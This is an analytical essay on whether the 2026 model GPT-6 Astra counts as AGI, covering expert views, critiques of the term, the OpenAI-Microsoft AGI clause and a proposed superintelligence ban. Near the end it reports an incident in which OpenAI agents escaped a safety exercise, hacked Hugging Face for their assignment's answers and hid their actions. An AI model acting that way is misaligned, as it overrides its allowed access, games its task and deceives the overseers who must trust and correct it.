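Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Su and colleagues found such a failure in their picture tests, where Astra misidentified a fox looking to the left as looking at the viewer. This refutes any claim that Astra matches all human mental abilities, which is how Walsh understood AGI, but it is only weak evidence against a claim that Astra matches most of them.

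Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a more basic objection. In response to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. But that reason would count equally against saying that Astra is not AGI. Her objection is a good one to an unqualified announcement, but it is weak when a verdict states which definition it uses.

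ARC Prize, which designed the games that Astra mastered, called Astra a step change but did not call it AGI. This was the most telling refusal because ARC Prize had the most to gain from making the claim. Announcing that it had detected the first AGI would have made it famous.

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. One expert's experience is weak evidence, and the new bound on prime numbers is a counterexample of sorts, since no mathematician had managed it. But if a model only speeds up what an expert can already do, the two have the same range of abilities, which is roughly what AGI was supposed to mean.

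### Who changed the standard?

People often accuse AI's critics of raising their standards whenever a machine meets them. The fair way to check this is to compare what each critic demanded after Astra with what that critic had written before.

ARC Prize did not raise its standard. When it launched the games in March, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its later changes to the scoring and software made the test easier.

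Forrester directs the charge mainly at Marcus. Its analysts say he helped to develop the definition based on ten mental abilities, but after Astra he turned to the ten tasks of his bet with Brundage, some of which look like tests of superintelligence. He and Brundage published those tasks in December 2024, ten months before the other definition appeared, so the dates don't suggest that he invented a harder test. Astra almost certainly fails both tests, so switching didn't spare him an unwelcome result.

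But Forrester has a point about how people use the bet. Astra's failure at the prize-calibre tasks is very weak evidence that it isn't AGI. Failure at the tasks for ordinary adults would be stronger evidence, but nobody has properly tested Astra on most of them.

Marcus changed his view of language models, though not his standard for AGI. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that large language models were not delivering the revolution that developers had promised and probably never would. Nine months later he found Astra impressive and credited the symbolic models it builds of each game, a kind of method he had campaigned for over nearly a decade. This explanation is consistent with his earlier writing, but it also protects his forecast, because he can attribute a language model's success to the part he had long recommended. He says that people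 outside OpenAI don't know enough about how Astra works to tell whether he is right.

The clearest changes were on the other side. 吴 recalls that in 2024 Huang said AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing nearly every exam that people have designed. Somebody could check that condition, but by September 2026 he offered no such condition. OpenAI had defined AGI in its charter, but its president later called it a "spiritual concept". Musser describes the same reversal across the field, where researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines on the far side of it, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it.

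### What later models changed

By early December OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models, and the evidence on learning had become much firmer. On the unfamiliar games, Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten Astra's score with the standard software, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had come close to a perfect score with software that preserved its reasoning. Models from at least three companies could now learn a short game efficiently, so anyone who called Astra AGI because of those games would have to say that all three companies had built AGI.

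The evidence on paid work changed less. METR's longer tests indicated that recent models could complete week-long software tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released that autumn, fully completed only about one in six of Harvey's legal tasks and did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Since this stronger version still fell short in November, it is unlikely that the September model could already outperform people at most valuable work without its testers noticing.

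## Whether the word "AGI" should be used, and what depends on it

Some writers think people should stop using the word "AGI" because whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends so heavily on the definition. This ambiguity is a minor problem in conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means, but a more serious one in a contract or a criminal law, where a judge may have to decide whether AGI exists.

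### The case against the word

Hanna and Bender (2025), a sociologist and a linguist, make the most hostile case against the term in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that it refers to no particular technology that is about to exist, and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Hanna and Bender think "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it. They argue that this awe makes a program that predicts words seem able to fix social services or do science by itself. It also gives politicians a reason to spend public money on AI and to hold back regulation, as with the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

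Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That is hard to reconcile with a model that proves theorems and lays out circuit boards. But their point about incentives doesn't depend on AI being weak. A company that raises money by promising AGI benefits if nobody can tell whether it has kept the promise. This incentive explains only some uses of the word, though. Yudkowsky, whom Hanna and Bender also discuss, talks about AGI because he fears that companies will build it.

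The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea that something special happens when AI reaches a certain level. Their essay, reprinted in Machine Learning Times as *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), appeared when OpenAI's o3 model had revived the debate about whether AGI already existed. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their view that treating AGI as a milestone is "seductive but misguided". They argue that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone can act on, and that AI's main effects will come from its gradual spread. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society.

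The small economic effects of models that matched professionals on GDPval fit this view. AI research may be an exception, because AI companies can immediately use a new model to help build the next one. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this is already happening. In that case, the milestone to watch for would be automated AI research, not AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the word "AGI" even if change isn't gradual.

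Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI programs filtered spam or read postcodes, every version of AGI was so far away that the differences hardly mattered. The best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. AI's abilities are so uneven that it could meet the various definitions many years apart. If it had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met them all at about the same time.

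Milan repeats a comparison by Andrew Conner on the Effective Altruism Forum that makes the same point. Someone in the nineteenth century might have imagined an "artificial general machine" that could do any physical work. Machines now dig far better than people and wash dishes about as well, but they can barely sew clothes. Nobody can say when machines overtook people at physical work in general, and knowing the date would not help anyone run a clothes factory. Milan also complains that people routinely say AGI is badly specified and then predict when it will arrive.

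Toner would replace the word "AGI" with the specific ability that the speaker expects to change the world. For example, full automation of AI research could make AI improve very rapidly. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment, and self-sufficient AI could survive without humans. Conscious AI would deserve moral consideration. A government would need a different plan for each of these, which is hard to see when they are all called AGI. Cotra also called for clearer milestones, in response to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI.

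Naming a specific ability instead of saying "AGI" makes clear which meaning is intended, but it can still be unclear what counts as having that ability. Cotra's test for automated AI research has a fairly exact threshold, while consciousness has no agreed test. Toner also suggests describing dramatic events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such an event would be easy to recognise, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

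She suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, and thinks it is still distant enough to be a useful direction. That word is already becoming less clear. In September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In November a Washington think tank renamed its AI programme. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* applies the new name to persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". Current models arguably do that already, so people discussing when superintelligence will arrive may soon mean different things by the word, as they do with AGI.

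### Do the borders matter yet?

The usual defence of the word "AGI" is that people can work on something before they define it. In his 2013 article for MIRI, Muehlhauser gave the examples of "number" and "self-driving car". People did arithmetic for thousands of years before mathematicians defined a number precisely, and engineers could improve a car's steering without agreeing on what counts as self-driving. But someone who buys the car needs to know whether they can safely fall asleep in it. Muehlhauser seems to have foreseen this difficulty, since he adopted Nilsson's employment test as a working definition and expected to replace it within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

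Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Its exact borders matter only when you are close, so someone driving from Chicago can head west for days without deciding whether Santa Cruz is part of it.

This is a good defence of how people used the word in 2005, but it implies that the critics' practical point about 2026 is right. Toner makes almost the same argument as Irving, but adds that the car has arrived. The evidence supports her, since Astra partly meets ARC Prize's definition but probably doesn't meet the one in OpenAI's charter.

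Irving's comparison also handles vagueness better than ambiguity. The Bay Area is one region with an unclear edge, while people who say "AGI" may mean different things. Two passengers bound for the Bay Area can share a car most of the way from Chicago, but if one means Napa and the other means San Jose, they will eventually need different roads, and they would have saved time by naming the town before they left.

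The word "AGI" is still useful for decisions that depend only on the general direction of AI progress. A student deciding whether to study AI safety, or a ministry deciding whether to hire people who understand AI, doesn't need to know which definition a model will meet first, but a company whose rights end when AGI arrives does.

### The clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft was in that position for almost seven years. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed $13 billion in total by January 2023, according to Huxiu. In return it got exclusive commercial rights to OpenAI's models and a share of the revenue. But if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to technology developed after that. OpenAI wanted the clause because its mission was for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and it considered AGI too important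 for one company to own.

The conditions changed several times. The table follows Huxiu's account.

| Date | What could end Microsoft's rights | Would two honest judges agree on when it applied? |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board declares that it has achieved AGI | On whether the board had declared it, yes; on whether it was right, no |
| 2023 | A second trigger: a system that can generate a certain profit, reportedly about $100 billion | Probably, if the contract also fixed the accounting |
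| October 2025 | The board declares AGI and an independent panel of experts confirms it | Perhaps not, but the panel's verdict would settle the matter |
| April 2026 | The licence ends in 2032 and the revenue share in 2030 | Yes |

The original contract between OpenAI and Microsoft did not clearly define AGI. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could declare AGI unilaterally. Both companies had a lot to gain from their own interpretation of the term. A declaration would have freed OpenAI from sharing its most valuable technology. Microsoft took in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly by selling computing power, so it had good reason to deny that AGI had arrived.

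Honest people inside OpenAI could also have disagreed about whether the company had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that within ten days of Astra's launch, three OpenAI executives gave three different answers. Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. If the old clause had still applied, the choice between these answers could have been worth billions of dollars.

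As Hanna and Bender say, the $100 billion measure is much better defined than the others, but it leaves some questions open, at least as the press has described it. The total could cover one year or many, and might or might not subtract the cost of training earlier models. If a system only has to be able to earn the money, someone has to forecast its profits.

Profit would be a poor test of generality even with more precise accounting, because it depends on the market as well as on the system. A program that did nothing but design excellent drugs might earn $100 billion, while an AI that could do every job might earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones at cost.

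The expert panel stopped OpenAI from being the only judge of its own claim. It didn't make AGI any easier to define, and a second panel might have reached the opposite verdict. In February 2026, the two companies jointly stated that the definition and the procedure were still in place, but they dropped both two months later.

The new terms are easy to apply because they use fixed dates, but they no longer tie Microsoft's licence to AGI. The licence will end in 2032 even if OpenAI never builds AGI, and Microsoft will keep it until then even if OpenAI builds AGI in 2028. Huxiu does not infer a motive from the change, since companies have many commercial reasons to rewrite a contract. Because of the change, though, Microsoft's rights were unaffected when Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept that September.

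### The bill to ban superintelligence

Two companies can rewrite an unclear contract, but a vague criminal law is harder to fix, and people may go to prison under it in the meantime. On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's launch, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

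*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, first defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI. Anyone who accepts the argument that AGI arrived in 2023 could conclude that the summary proposed to ban that year's chatbots.

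The bill they introduced three weeks later seems to have a stricter definition. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Two honest judges could still disagree about a system as uneven as Astra, because one might look at its average ability while the other might require it to beat humans in every field. They would have even more trouble judging whether it could disempower humanity, because nobody can safely test that.

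A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be illegal under the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

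Reason argues that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Judges might debate whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

"Automate" is less clear than Reason suggests, though. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code but failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method. One judge could say that it automates research because it does much of the work, and another could say that it doesn't because people still do the rest. The trait about deception probably covers too much. If it means only that a program can mislead someone, even the 1960s chatbot ELIZA has it, because it fooled some people in Turing tests. Courts would presumably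 read the trait more narrowly, but they might not all read it the same way.

The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies are already losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the incident they stressed most, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if their AI outgrew their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

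For people who accept that case, the breadth of the precursor traits may be an advantage, because a law that applies only once everyone agrees that a system is superintelligent could come too late to stop it. Casar called for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control", so covering some existing systems may be intentional. But he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs from it. Developers would need to know which of their systems the ban covers, especially since Reason notes that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

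Someone can agree about the danger without supporting the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the United States needs an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but he considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, used a more exact threshold. According to CongressDocket's summary, it defined an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Two judges with accurate training records would nearly always agree on whether a system qualified. But like the dates in the Microsoft agreement, the number is only loosely connected to what people are worried about. Depending on how efficient the training method is, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and a harmless one above it.

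Some of the precursor traits could have a test that is both exact and relevant. For weapons, the new department could randomly divide volunteers with basic scientific training into two groups, give one group access to the AI, and ask both to plan safe laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those used in weapons work. The rules would state in advance how much better the group with AI must do for the system to count as dangerous. Experts would still argue about whether the tasks were a good substitute, but they could do so before anyone faced prosecution.
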